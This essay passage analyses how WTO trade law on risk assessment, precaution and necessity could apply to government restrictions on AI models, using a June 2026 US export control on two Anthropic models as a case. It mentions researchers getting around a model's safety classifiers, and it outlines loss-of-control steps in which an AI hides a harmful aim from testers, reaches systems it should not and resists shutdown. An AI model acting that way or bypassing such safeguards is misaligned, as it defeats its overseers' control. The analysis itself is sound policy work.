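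In a later dispute over Australian restrictions on apples, the Appellate Body said that a panel should accept the underlying science if it is legitimate by the standards of the relevant scientific community. The panel should examine the reasoning more closely, checking that it is objective and coherent and that the evidence supports the conclusions.

Suppose a regulator bans an AI model and cites an experiment in which people without training in biology made fewer laboratory errors when a chatbot advised them. A panel following this approach would ask whether biologists accept such methods, and then whether the ban follows from the result, but it would not rerun the experiment. If the experiment used a more capable model than the banned one, the ban would be hard to defend even if every measurement was right.

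A government cannot escape this scrutiny by announcing an ambitious safety goal. Europe's goal in the hormones dispute was "no (avoidable) risk". The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that such a goal may affect what a government studies, because a stricter country may need research that was not needed for an international standard. But the goal must not make the risk assessment less rigorous or determine its result in advance.

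### Acting before the evidence is in

Article 5.7 contains the exception for provisional measures, which a government may take when the evidence is too thin for a risk assessment. In the apples case, the Appellate Body repeated four conditions from an earlier dispute, all of which a government must meet:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
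- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, in numbers or in words. Japan argued that Article 5.7 should also cover "unresolved uncertainty", meaning doubts that remain after much research. The Appellate Body answered that uncertainty differs from insufficient evidence. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain is uncertain about tomorrow but has enough evidence for a forecast. Scientists and growers had accumulated about 200 years of research and experience with fire blight, and the panel's experts were confident in this evidence, so Japan could not use the Article 5.7 exception.

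Japan's argument had some merit, though. The Appellate Body accepted that even a large body of evidence can be insufficient if the research has not produced reliable results. Parts of AI safety research fit that description better than the research on apples did.

The last two conditions make the exception hard to abuse. A government using safety as a pretext has little reason to fund research that might prove it wrong, or to set a date for reconsidering its ban. Europe did not invoke Article 5.7 in the first hormones case because it maintained that its evidence already justified a permanent ban. *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* (Mercurio and Shao, 2010) credits the tribunals with balancing governments' trade obligations against their freedom to take precautions, but finds that the case law has not developed smoothly.

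### What a risk assessment for AI would contain

A government might want to ban a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) because it fears the model will help someone make a biological weapon. If the government followed the SPS cases, its assessment would need at least to name the harm, explain how the model could lead to it, assess how likely that is, and give evidence about this particular model.

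"A threat to national security" is too vague a harm, for the same reason that the risk of cancer was. Researchers could study a more specific harm, such as a person without training in biology making and releasing a known pathogen.

The pathway would run from the model's answers to the attack. The attacker must choose a pathogen, obtain materials, carry out the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen and release it. A model that writes good summaries of published papers may help with the choice but not with the laboratory work. The assessment should identify which obstacles the model removes and which remain.

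Evidence of the risk should show how much the model increases the likelihood of harm. If *p* is the chance that an attacker succeeds with the model and *q* the chance without it, a ban can reduce that chance by at most *p* − *q*. If 12 percent of novices in an experiment completed a task using the model and 11 percent completed it using a search engine and other available models, the increase would be one percentage point, and citing the 12 percent would be misleading. In his estimate, Lucier similarly separated the estrogen that farmers add from the much larger amount that people take in from other sources.

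Governments would probably find it hardest to provide evidence about the particular model. A study showing that large language models can assist with biology is relevant but too general, like the cancer agency's reports on hormones. An assessment of "models from country X" would repeat Japan's mistake of grouping nursery stock with apples. The version and the conditions of use also matter. Users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a test with the safeguards in place would underestimate the danger, just as studies of properly used hormones did not show what happens when farmers break the rules. Government tests of Chinese models at least concern identifiable products.

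But legislators also write rules for models that do not exist yet. A vetoed Californian bill was meant to reduce the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A government could not test those models, but it could still produce evidence of a trend, for example by showing that a dangerous ability had improved steadily with training computation across several generations of models. Such evidence might justify requiring tests of any new model above a threshold, but it would not justify banning them all, because a heavier measure needs stronger evidence. A regulator who set the threshold just above the largest domestic model would have to show why the trend justifies starting tests there.

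### Misuse and loss of control

How much of this evidence a government could gather depends on the danger. Misuse by people is relatively easy to study. Researchers can compare novices who have access to a model with novices who don't, or they can have the model attack computer systems built for the purpose. Fraud and cyberattacks also happen often enough for researchers to track their frequency. Biological attacks are too rare for their past frequency to help much, but researchers can still measure how much a model contributes to each step of an attack.

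A risk that can be measured may still be uncertain. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That reason establishes only a possibility, so it would fail the test that Australia failed over salmon, which required an evaluation of probability. It might pass the more lenient test for food, which requires only the potential for harm. Anyone who borrows from the SPS Agreement therefore has to decide which definition to use. The pest definition, which applied to salmon, suits misuse better in one respect, because the spread of a pest and the misuse of a model both depend on a series of events, any of which might not happen. But it seems odd to apply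 the stricter standard of evidence, used for a disease that kills fish, to a danger that could kill a great many people.

The risk is harder to estimate for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. No such catastrophe has occurred, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Developers have recorded smaller incidents in which AI agents evaded restrictions, but nobody knows how to convert a count of those into the probability of a catastrophe.

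The best evidence so far comes from developers' own reports and outside reviews of them. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

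This evidence is unusual by the standards of the SPS cases. METR did reach a qualitative estimate, and Japan's fire blight case suggests that doubt about an estimate does not make the evidence insufficient. But the experts in that case were confident in their methods, while METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a greater danger if there were one. That doubt is more serious, because a method that might miss a danger provides only weak evidence that the risk is low. Loss of control therefore seems to belong under something like Article 5.7, with provisional measures, further research and review, while the evidence on many kinds of misuse could support an ordinary risk assessment.

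The review would have to come soon, because an estimate that depends mainly on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Access to evidence is also a problem. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that had only the public version would have reached a more favorable view than the full evidence warranted. When a developer refuses access, it would be fairer to treat the evidence as insufficient, which permits a temporary restriction, than to follow the ruling on the hormone for which nobody would share data.

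Breaking the danger into steps, as the apples panel did, could help in assessing the risk of loss of control. A model would have to acquire a harmful aim, conceal it during testing, gain access to systems it should not reach and resist attempts to shut it down. Researchers can study each step separately, but multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent could understate the risk. If three independent steps each have a 1-in-10 chance, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If a model that manages the first has an even chance at each of the other two, the chance is 1 in 40. The steps probably are related, because a model capable enough to deceive its testers may also be good at breaking into computers. An AI system might also look for another route when one is blocked, which bacteria on an apple do not do.

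### The dispute over precaution

Some people think it is a mistake to demand this much evidence when the risk is catastrophic. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to address the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive action against serious and irreversible harm. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how probable extinction is, but they think the size of the potential harm and governments' duty to protect the right to life together make up for this.

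It seems unreasonable to wait for proof when the proof would be the catastrophe itself. WTO law offers some support for acting sooner. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body wrote that panels should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence and precaution when they face irreversible harm, such as loss of life. In 2001 it upheld France's asbestos ban against a complaint from Canada, holding that a government defending a health measure under the GATT exceptions need not quantify the risk or follow majority scientific opinion. Article 5.7 was written to let governments act early.

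The asbestos case gives the argument limited support, because scientists had established long before 2001 that asbestos causes cancer, and people had died of it in large numbers. The case shows that a government may respond firmly to a proven danger without calculating the exact risk, but not that it may ban a product because experts worry about it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That result is striking and a good reason to investigate, but it is evidence of what researchers believe, and even Lucier's far more precise opinion was not enough to support a ban on beef.

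Opponents reply that precaution without limits would excuse any ban. Many WTO members suspected that Europe used precaution to shelter inefficient farmers. The worry is more acute when the risk is extinction, because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A government could use that figure to justify restricting almost any advanced model, since nobody can show that the chance is smaller than one in a million. Its rival could ban that government's models on the same grounds. Bans can also create small catastrophic risks, since a ban might keep a country from using a foreign model that would have detected an attack.

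In the hormones case, Europe argued that the precautionary principle had become part of customary international law. The United States called it merely an "approach", and Canada called it an emerging principle. The Appellate Body thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to decide. It found that the principle, whatever its status, did not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment. It also found that the principle was already reflected in Article 5.7 and in each government's right to choose a high level of protection.

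That compromise works quite well for AI. It lets a government act on limited evidence, as long as it keeps looking for more and remains willing to change its mind. But the argument for precaution doesn't fully match many of the restrictions that governments might defend with it. Druzin and colleagues argue for regulating AI development in general, which gives little support to a rule that covers only foreign models. A government also hasn't really adopted the precautionary principle if it invokes the principle only when a competitor's model becomes popular.

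### How neutral is the science?

The SPS Agreement's negotiators hoped that science would provide a neutral standard. Prévost thinks they expected too much of science. Risk assessors have to fill gaps in knowledge with assumptions, models and extrapolations, and their choices depend partly on the values of their scientific community. Two competent teams can therefore draw different but scientifically valid conclusions from the same data. Schropp (2012) argues that some of a risk assessor's decisions necessarily involve subjective trade-offs and that outsiders cannot review these decisions.

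Testing an AI model involves many such decisions. Evaluators must choose how hard to look for a dangerous ability before concluding that the model lacks it. If they stop early, they may miss the danger, and if they continue for months with expert help, they may credit the model with what the experts contributed. They must also decide how large a safety margin to leave for users who are cleverer than they are. A security agency and a developers' association would probably decide differently without either making a scientific error.

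Prévost's other objection is that the SPS Agreement, as tribunals have read it, lets a government respond to public fears only after science has established a risk. Governments often regulate because voters are afraid, without any wish to protect domestic firms. She notes that European governments had responded to consumers' fears in the disputes over hormones and genetically modified food, which were among those where compliance proved difficult. Many people's fears about AI likewise go beyond what research has established, so a government that restricted AI in response could fail the evidence test even if it had no protectionist motive.

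Despite these criticisms, most scholars, including Prévost, have not given up on science. She believes it makes regulation more rational and protectionism harder if tribunals recognize its limits. The Appellate Body has largely done so by letting regulators rely on minority scientific opinions, assess risks without numbers and consider risks from people who break the rules. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* defends the Appellate Body's approach as sensitive to most of the controversial issues. Prévost also quotes the legal scholar Jacqueline Peel, who thinks that having to respond to a risk assessment forces regulators to state their objectives and explain their choice of means.

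Peel's point holds even if AI science stays unsettled for years. Evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, but anyone can see whether a government tested the model it banned, compared it with those it allowed and published its reasoning. A government that did none of this may still be sincere. Europe kept its hormone ban through years of American and Canadian retaliation, which suggests it cared a great deal about keeping the beef out, but pressure from either worried consumers or well-organized farmers could explain that.

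## Asking whether a less restrictive measure would work

A government can have a genuine purpose and good evidence of a danger, and still restrict trade more than it needs to. WTO law deals with this through the necessity test. The test has several versions, but in all of them a measure basically fails if there is a reasonably available alternative that reaches the government's chosen level of protection and restricts trade less.

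Suppose a country bans imported toys because some have lead in the paint. If customs officers can test shipments cheaply and keep lead out as reliably as the ban does, the ban fails because it is more restrictive than necessary. If the best test misses one bad toy in ten and the country will accept no lead at all, the ban passes. Nobody has to establish why officials preferred the ban. Protectionist rules still tend to fail, because a ministry that wants to keep foreign toys out has a reason to ignore any method that would make it safe to let them in.

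### Three versions of the test

The leading interpretation of the word "necessary" in the general exceptions comes from a dispute over beef sales in Korea. Korea required small shops to sell either domestic or imported beef, but not both. It argued that butchers would otherwise pass off cheap foreign beef as Korean, and it relied on the exception for measures necessary to enforce domestic laws, including laws against deception.

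In 2000 the WTO Appellate Body held that a measure can be "necessary" without being indispensable, but that it must be much closer to indispensable than to merely helpful. When a measure is not indispensable, a panel has to weigh how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. The more important the aim, the more readily a panel should accept the measure as necessary.

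Korea lost because it already used a less restrictive measure against the same kind of fraud. Butchers could pass off meat from Korean dairy cattle as meat from Hanwoo, the prized native breed, but Korea let them sell both in one shop and relied on inspections, records and fines. It also didn't require separate restaurants for imported beef, although restaurants sold nearly half of it. Korea had not shown that ordinary policing would fail in butchers' shops. The Appellate Body also observed that separate shops put most of the cost of preventing fraud on imported beef and its sellers.

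Brazil did better in 2007 defending a ban on imported retreaded tires, which are used tires with new tread. Retreads wear out sooner than new tires and become waste. Mosquitoes that carry dengue breed in rainwater that collects in discarded tires, and burning tires releases toxic smoke. The Appellate Body held that a measure this restrictive must make a material contribution to its aim, not a marginal one. Brazil could show this by reasoning as well as by numbers, and the benefits could take years to appear. The European Communities proposed alternatives such as better collection and disposal of old tires. Brazil was already doing some of this, and several disposal methods had health risks of their own, while the ban prevented some of the waste. The Appellate Body accepted the ban as necessary, but Brazil lost the case because of exemptions it had made.

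Although the defending government has the burden of proof under the general exceptions, it does not have to rule out every possible alternative. The complaining government proposes alternatives, and the defending government then explains why they are unsuitable. An alternative is not reasonably available if it exists only in theory, for example because it would be prohibitively expensive or pose serious technical difficulties. Tribunals take the same approach to the exceptions in GATS.

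Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement shifts the burden of proof to the complaining government, which must show that a technical rule restricts trade more than necessary to fulfill a legitimate objective, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". The last phrase makes the stakes relevant, so if nobody is sure that a less restrictive alternative would work, a panel has more reason to hesitate before rejecting a rule on valves for nuclear reactors than one on garden chairs.

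Article 5.6 of the SPS Agreement also puts the burden of proof on the complaining government. It is the version of the test most forgiving to the regulating government in one respect, because the alternative must be *significantly* less restrictive. An alternative that only saved exporters a little paperwork would not qualify. The alternative must also be technically and economically feasible.

The weighing that the Appellate Body introduced in Korea's case is hard to reconcile with a government's freedom to choose its level of protection. If a country may decide to accept almost no risk, a panel can hardly tell it that the last bit of safety was not worth the lost trade. In practice, panels have usually relied mostly on comparing the measure with alternatives, and the weighing has mainly affected how strictly they make that comparison.

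### Plain cigarette packs

The most thorough examination of a measure's contribution came in a dispute over Australia's cigarette packaging rules. Since December 2012, Australia has required companies to sell tobacco in drab dark brown packs that show the brand name in a standard typeface and carry no logos. Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Indonesia complained that this broke Article 2.2, among other rules. Imports supplied the whole Australian market, so no local cigarette maker stood to gain. A panel ruled for Australia in 2018. The WTO Appellate Body's *Australia* (2020), a report of more than 200 pages, rejected appeals by Honduras and the Dominican Republic.

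The complaining countries argued mainly that plain packs do nothing to reduce smoking. Australia replied that plain packs would make tobacco less appealing, make the health warnings more effective and stop the packaging from misleading people about the harm. As a result, it said, fewer people would start smoking or go back to it, and more would quit.

The panel examined each link. It began with research on how plain packs might work, which suggested that they could change how people saw cigarettes and that this would influence at least some smokers. It then looked at how people had reacted to the packs since the law took effect, whether more of them had tried to quit, how many still smoked and how much. Smoking had fallen, and the evidence was consistent with plain packs having helped. But Australia had introduced larger graphic warnings at the same time, and the panel could not separate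 the effect of the packs from that of the warnings and other policies. It concluded that the packs, in combination with those policies, made a "meaningful" contribution. The Appellate Body left this finding in place, and understood "meaningful" to mean rather modest.

A measure can therefore pass without anyone knowing exactly how much it achieves. This helps with AI restrictions, because developers usually run several safeguards at once and it is hard to tell which of them prevented an attack.

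The WTO Appellate Body also noticed a tension in the complaining countries' arguments. They wanted the panel to rely more on results so far and less on predictions when assessing the effect on smoking, but to do the opposite for trade. This was because the trade results so far did not help them: higher cigarette prices had more than made up for the fall in sales, so the market's value had gone up. AI developers who oppose a rule may be tempted to argue the same way, demanding proof that it has already prevented harm while forecasting the sales they will lose because of it.

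As a fallback, the complaining countries argued that Australia could instead have raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, raised tobacco taxes, run better anti-smoking campaigns or had officials vet packs before sale. The panel rejected all four, and the appeal concerned only the age limit and the taxes.

The panel had accepted that each of these two could make a "meaningful" contribution, the same word it had used for plain packs. The parties agreed, for instance, that a 10 percent rise in price would cut tobacco consumption by about 4 percent (a price elasticity of about 0.4). The panel nevertheless found that neither alternative was equivalent to plain packs, because neither dealt with the design of the packs, and dropping plain packs would leave a gap in a comprehensive policy.

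The Appellate Body thought this was a mistake. Australia's aim was to reduce smoking, and changing the packs was only a way to do that. A tax that reduced smoking by the same amount would be equivalent, even if the packs stayed the same. Plain packs also reinforced other policies, but that did not by itself show that a tax would fall short, since the panel had already counted that effect when it called the packs' contribution meaningful.

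Australia won anyway, because the complaining countries had not shown that a higher age limit or higher taxes would restrict trade less. Imports supplied the whole market, so any alternative that cut smoking as much as plain packs would cut the volume of imports by the same amount.

That reason would not apply to most AI measures. Ordinary use of tobacco causes the harm, so reducing the harm means selling less tobacco. But a small share of AI model users cause most of the harm that worries governments, and a measure aimed at those users could leave nearly all trade unaffected. Proposing a less restrictive alternative should therefore be more likely to succeed against a ban on an AI model than it was against plain tobacco packaging.

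The Appellate Body's distinction between means and ends matters for AI too. If a government describes its aim as "keeping foreigners from using this model", only a ban on foreigners can achieve it, whereas several other measures might work if the aim is to stop foreign intelligence services from using the model in cyberattacks.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

That was roughly the choice in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two models made by Anthropic, an American company. This export control on a domestic firm did not shelter anyone from imports, so the case is useful for examining necessity but not disguised protectionism. No government brought it to the WTO, where the United States would probably have invoked the national security exception.

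Anthropic had released the models, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards that let them use the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

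On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

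Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reported on a copy of the letter that Bloomberg had seen. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls his choice of legal authority odd, because one of the regulations he cited concerns users from a defined set of countries, while the order applied to all foreign nationals, so people from other countries lost access too.

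The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but he kept the requirement for Fable 5. On June 30 he wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day.

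Meanwhile, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. This was a serious argument, because the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, is not an export. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, no court decided whether the order was lawful or necessary.

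### How much the order contributed

A panel applying the necessity test would first ask how much the order reduced the danger. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities Fable had identified for the Amazon researchers. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, taking Fable offline did very little to stop a Chinese intelligence service from doing what the researchers had done.

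Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government may also have feared something broader than the method in the report. It learned of a weakness within three days of Fable's release, so others might follow, and the model behind Fable's safeguards is the same as Mythos. Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It also concedes that making any model fully resistant to such bypasses is probably impossible. By June 30 nobody had reported a universal bypass, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior, but Fable had been released only three weeks earlier and had been offline for most of that time.

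On this broader view, the order made a real contribution, because no foreign service could use either model through Anthropic while both were off. That is probably enough to pass, since plain packaging made only a modest contribution. But the restriction was about as severe as it could be. Foreign customers lost all access, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions allies whose cyber capabilities suffered as a result. A WTO necessity test would not count the loss to American users, because it concerns only trade, but anyone who borrows the test for domestic policy should include it.

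### Staged access, customer checks and stronger filters

One alternative was staged access, in which a developer gives a model to vetted organizations before anyone else. The government adopted it on June 26, when it let trusted partners have Mythos back. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, could return first because the protection against its misuse came mainly from knowing who the customers were. Fable relied on filters, which the Amazon researchers had got around.

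Staged access was arguably available from the start for Mythos, because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. The government could have exempted the existing partners in its June 12 letter. Its best defense is that it needed time to examine them. Axios reports that the Commerce Department evaluated the risk of diversion (the model reaching people who should not have it) before Lutnick decided that the safeguards were appropriate. Two weeks is not long for such a review, but Anthropic had given the partners the model to defend computer systems, and the department could have let them keep using it during the review. Cutting them off seems the hardest part of the order to justify.

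Staged access would have been much less of an improvement for Fable, because limiting a public product to a list of trusted organizations excludes nearly all of its foreign customers. Staged access is at least feasible, though. Mayer Brown notes that another developer released its new models to a small group of trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request, and described this as a short-term step.

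The government could have written a narrower rule that barred only users connected to the countries it was worried about and required Anthropic to verify who its customers were. Shortening the list of forbidden nationalities would not have been enough by itself, because a company that cannot tell a Russian from a Canadian would still have to turn the model off for everyone. The government would also have had to give Anthropic time to build a system of checks, perhaps based on identity documents, company registrations and payment details.

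Intelligence services are good at setting up front companies and borrowing identities, so some would get through. But the order as written had the same weakness. It let Americans keep using the models, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have been only as effective as those checks. The near-complete protection came from the shutdown, a side effect of the short notice. If a government defending the order claimed credit for the shutdown's effect on security, it could hardly blame Anthropic for the effect on trade.

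Stronger filters would have restricted trade the least. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but customers everywhere keep access to the model. Anthropic also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

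Attackers can try repeatedly, so a filter that blocks 99 percent of attempts may still let one through. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. However, real attempts would not be independent, the company could suspend an account that kept triggering the filter, and Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. More importantly, the 99 percent figure describes one known technique, so it gives little indication of how well the filter would block a technique that nobody has reported yet.

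The new filter also did not exist on June 12. A government can't choose an alternative before someone has built it, so the answer to the necessity test may change within weeks. A brief shutdown of Fable may have been the only quick way to deal with a weakness of unknown size. By the end of the month, Anthropic and the government had examined the weakness and the company had a filter for it, so a continued shutdown would have been very difficult to defend. Under Article 2.3 of the TBT Agreement, a government may not keep a technical rule if circumstances have changed and it can now deal with them in a less restrictive way.

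A panel may also consider alternatives in combination, as the panel in the tobacco case did. Filters catch careless attackers, customer checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and staged access gives testers time to find weaknesses before the public can. The June settlement also combined measures. Besides the new filter, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, notify officials quickly of significant bypasses and provide computing power for government testing.

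The Commerce Department's quick retreat suggests that it came to regard these measures as sufficient, though it may also have been responding to complaints from customers and allies. The retreat does not prove that the measures would have been sufficient on June 12.

### How the chosen level of protection changes the answer

The comparison so far omits the level of protection because Lutnick did not state one publicly, but that level alone can decide the outcome. The numbers in the table below are all invented. The second column gives the share of foreign customers who keep their access under each measure, and the third gives the yearly chance that someone uses the model in a serious attack. The remaining columns show whether the measure would satisfy a government that accepts a chance of at most 5 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

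| Measure (invented numbers) | Foreign customers who keep access | Yearly chance of a serious attack | Accepts 5% | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 100% | 8% | No | No | No |
| Stronger filters | 98% | 3% | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger filters and customer checks | 85% | 0.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trusted partners only | 5% | 0.3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete shutdown | 0% | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

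For the same model with the same dangers, whether the shutdown passes the necessity test depends on how much risk the government accepts. If it accepts a 5 percent chance, the shutdown fails, because stronger filters reach that level and let 98 percent of foreign customers stay. At 1 percent, filters alone are not enough, but filters with customer checks are, so the shutdown still fails. At 0.1 percent, only the shutdown is enough, so it passes.

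The difference between the versions of the test would matter at a level of 0.5 percent. The only alternative to a shutdown that reaches this level is admitting just trusted partners, which keeps 5 percent of foreign customers. Because that is less restrictive, the shutdown would fail under the TBT Agreement. Under the SPS version, the government could argue that keeping 5 percent of foreign customers is not a *significant* improvement.

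Real estimates would also be much vaguer than these. Suppose experts could say only that filters and customer checks together leave a chance of between 0.2 and 3 percent. These measures might or might not be enough for a government that accepts 1 percent, so the result of a dispute would depend on who had to prove whether they were. Under the TBT Agreement, the complaining government would have to prove that they were enough, and it would probably lose.

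### When a government accepts almost no risk

The table's last column points to the main weakness of the necessity test for AI. Every alternative to a ban leaves some risk, and when the possible harm is a catastrophe, a government can plausibly refuse to accept more than a tiny chance of it. The government can then justify rejecting almost any alternative, whether it sincerely fears the catastrophe or only wants to keep out a competitor.

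The government's own measure has to reach the level of protection it announces. Korea maintained that ordinary policing could not achieve its goal of eliminating fraud in butchers' shops. The Appellate Body doubted that Korea really wanted to eliminate fraud, because that would probably have required a total ban on imported beef. It assumed that Korea wanted to reduce fraud considerably, and judged the alternatives by that goal. Two years earlier, in the dispute over Australian salmon, it had held that when a government does not state its level of protection precisely, a panel may infer the level from the measure the government applies.

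The same reasoning would have worked against a claim that the order on Anthropic aimed at zero risk. The Commerce Department left other models available that, according to Anthropic, could do everything described in the Amazon report. It allowed Americans to use Fable and Mythos, although a foreign intelligence service could recruit an American. On June 30 it accepted a filter that does not block every attempt. The government therefore accepted some risk, whatever it claimed, and a panel could ask whether a less restrictive measure would work as well.

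An extreme goal also does not excuse a measure that achieves little. If a country bans one foreign model while five others with the same abilities remain on sale, attackers will switch to those, and the country will be hardly any closer to zero risk. Brazil's ban on retreaded tires had to make a material contribution to its goal, even though that goal was to reduce the risk "to the maximum extent possible". This may be the most useful reply to an extreme goal in AI cases, because a panel can make it without questioning the goal.

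The risks a ban creates also matter. The organizations that lost Mythos in June were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. If a shutdown lowers the chance of an attack with the model by one percentage point but adds two points to the chance that other attacks succeed, the country is less safe, and a government that truly accepted almost no risk would not want the shutdown. A real assessment should include this effect, which the invented table leaves out.

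These replies work against governments that are inconsistent or careless, but not against a country that bars every advanced model, domestic and foreign, and accepts losing their benefits. No filter can match the protection of a complete ban, and WTO law lets each country choose its own level of protection. A panel could in theory apply the weighing from Korea's case and find that a tiny reduction in risk does not justify an enormous restriction. But that weighing favors vital aims, and it is hard to think of a more vital one than preventing a catastrophe.

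The complaining side would also find it hard to prove that an alternative such as a filter is reliable enough. If testers attack a filter *n* times and never succeed, they can be about 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million failed attempts, and the result would hold only for the methods they had tried. Comparing measures in words, as the panel did with cigarettes, avoids such calculations but could hide important differences. A filter that fails once in a thousand attacks and one that fails once in a million might both be called very strong, but the difference is large if one failure could kill thousands of people.

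Governments could partly address this by stating what level of protection they want, and what would persuade them to lift the restriction, before anyone proposes alternatives. Australia did something like this when it set a target of reducing smoking to 10 percent of the population by 2018. An AI regulator could announce that it will admit a model once independent testers have tried for a set number of hours to get around its safeguards and failed.

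Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a bypass is serious enough to act on. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Their proposal scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so a government might prefer to write its own. Under any such scale, a bypass that only let people do what other available models already allow should score low for what it adds, and a government that shut a model down over it would need to justify the decision.

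## Comparing the treatment of providers and of similar risks

In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes flavored with clove, fruit or candy to discourage young people from starting to smoke. Indonesia, which made nearly all the clove cigarettes that Americans smoked, complained to the WTO but could not show that the ban was stricter than necessary. It won anyway, because Congress had exempted menthol cigarettes, which American companies made and which also appeal to young smokers.

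A government can therefore lose because of what it chose not to restrict. Two comparisons can reveal such gaps. Comparing suppliers shows whether foreign firms are treated worse than domestic firms, or than firms from other countries, without a good reason. Comparing risks shows whether a government is strict about one danger and relaxed about a similar one. Neither comparison requires knowing exactly how dangerous a product is, which helps when the product is an AI model.

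### Clove and menthol cigarettes

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires a government's technical rules to treat imports no less favorably than "like products" made at home or in any other country. Applying this requirement to the cigarette ban took three steps.

The first was to decide whether clove and menthol cigarettes were like products. The panel had looked at the purpose of the ban, but the WTO Appellate Body thought it should have asked whether the two products compete. The United States objected that they barely do, since mostly young people smoke cloves while people of all ages smoke menthols. But competition in one part of the market is enough, and young people saw both as suitable for starting to smoke. A product's dangers matter at this step only if they affect how it competes, for example because customers avoid it. A Chinese coding model and an American one would probably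 be like products if programmers switch between them, even if security officials trust only one.

The next question was whether the ban changed the conditions of competition to the detriment of imports. It did, because clove cigarettes disappeared from American shops while menthols stayed. The panel found that the ban imposed costs on producers in Indonesia and none on any American company. The United States wanted to count menthol cigarettes from other countries among the imports, which would have made the ban look less one-sided. The Appellate Body replied that only imports from the complaining country count. If China challenged a restriction on its AI models, the government that imposed it could not defend it by pointing out that Canadian models sell freely.

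In the last step, the government can explain why its rule harms imports. Technical rules always distinguish between products, and some of those distinctions will happen to hurt imports. The Appellate Body therefore read Article 2.1 as permitting the harm if it "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". A panel decides this by examining how the rule is designed and how it operates, and in particular whether it is even-handed.

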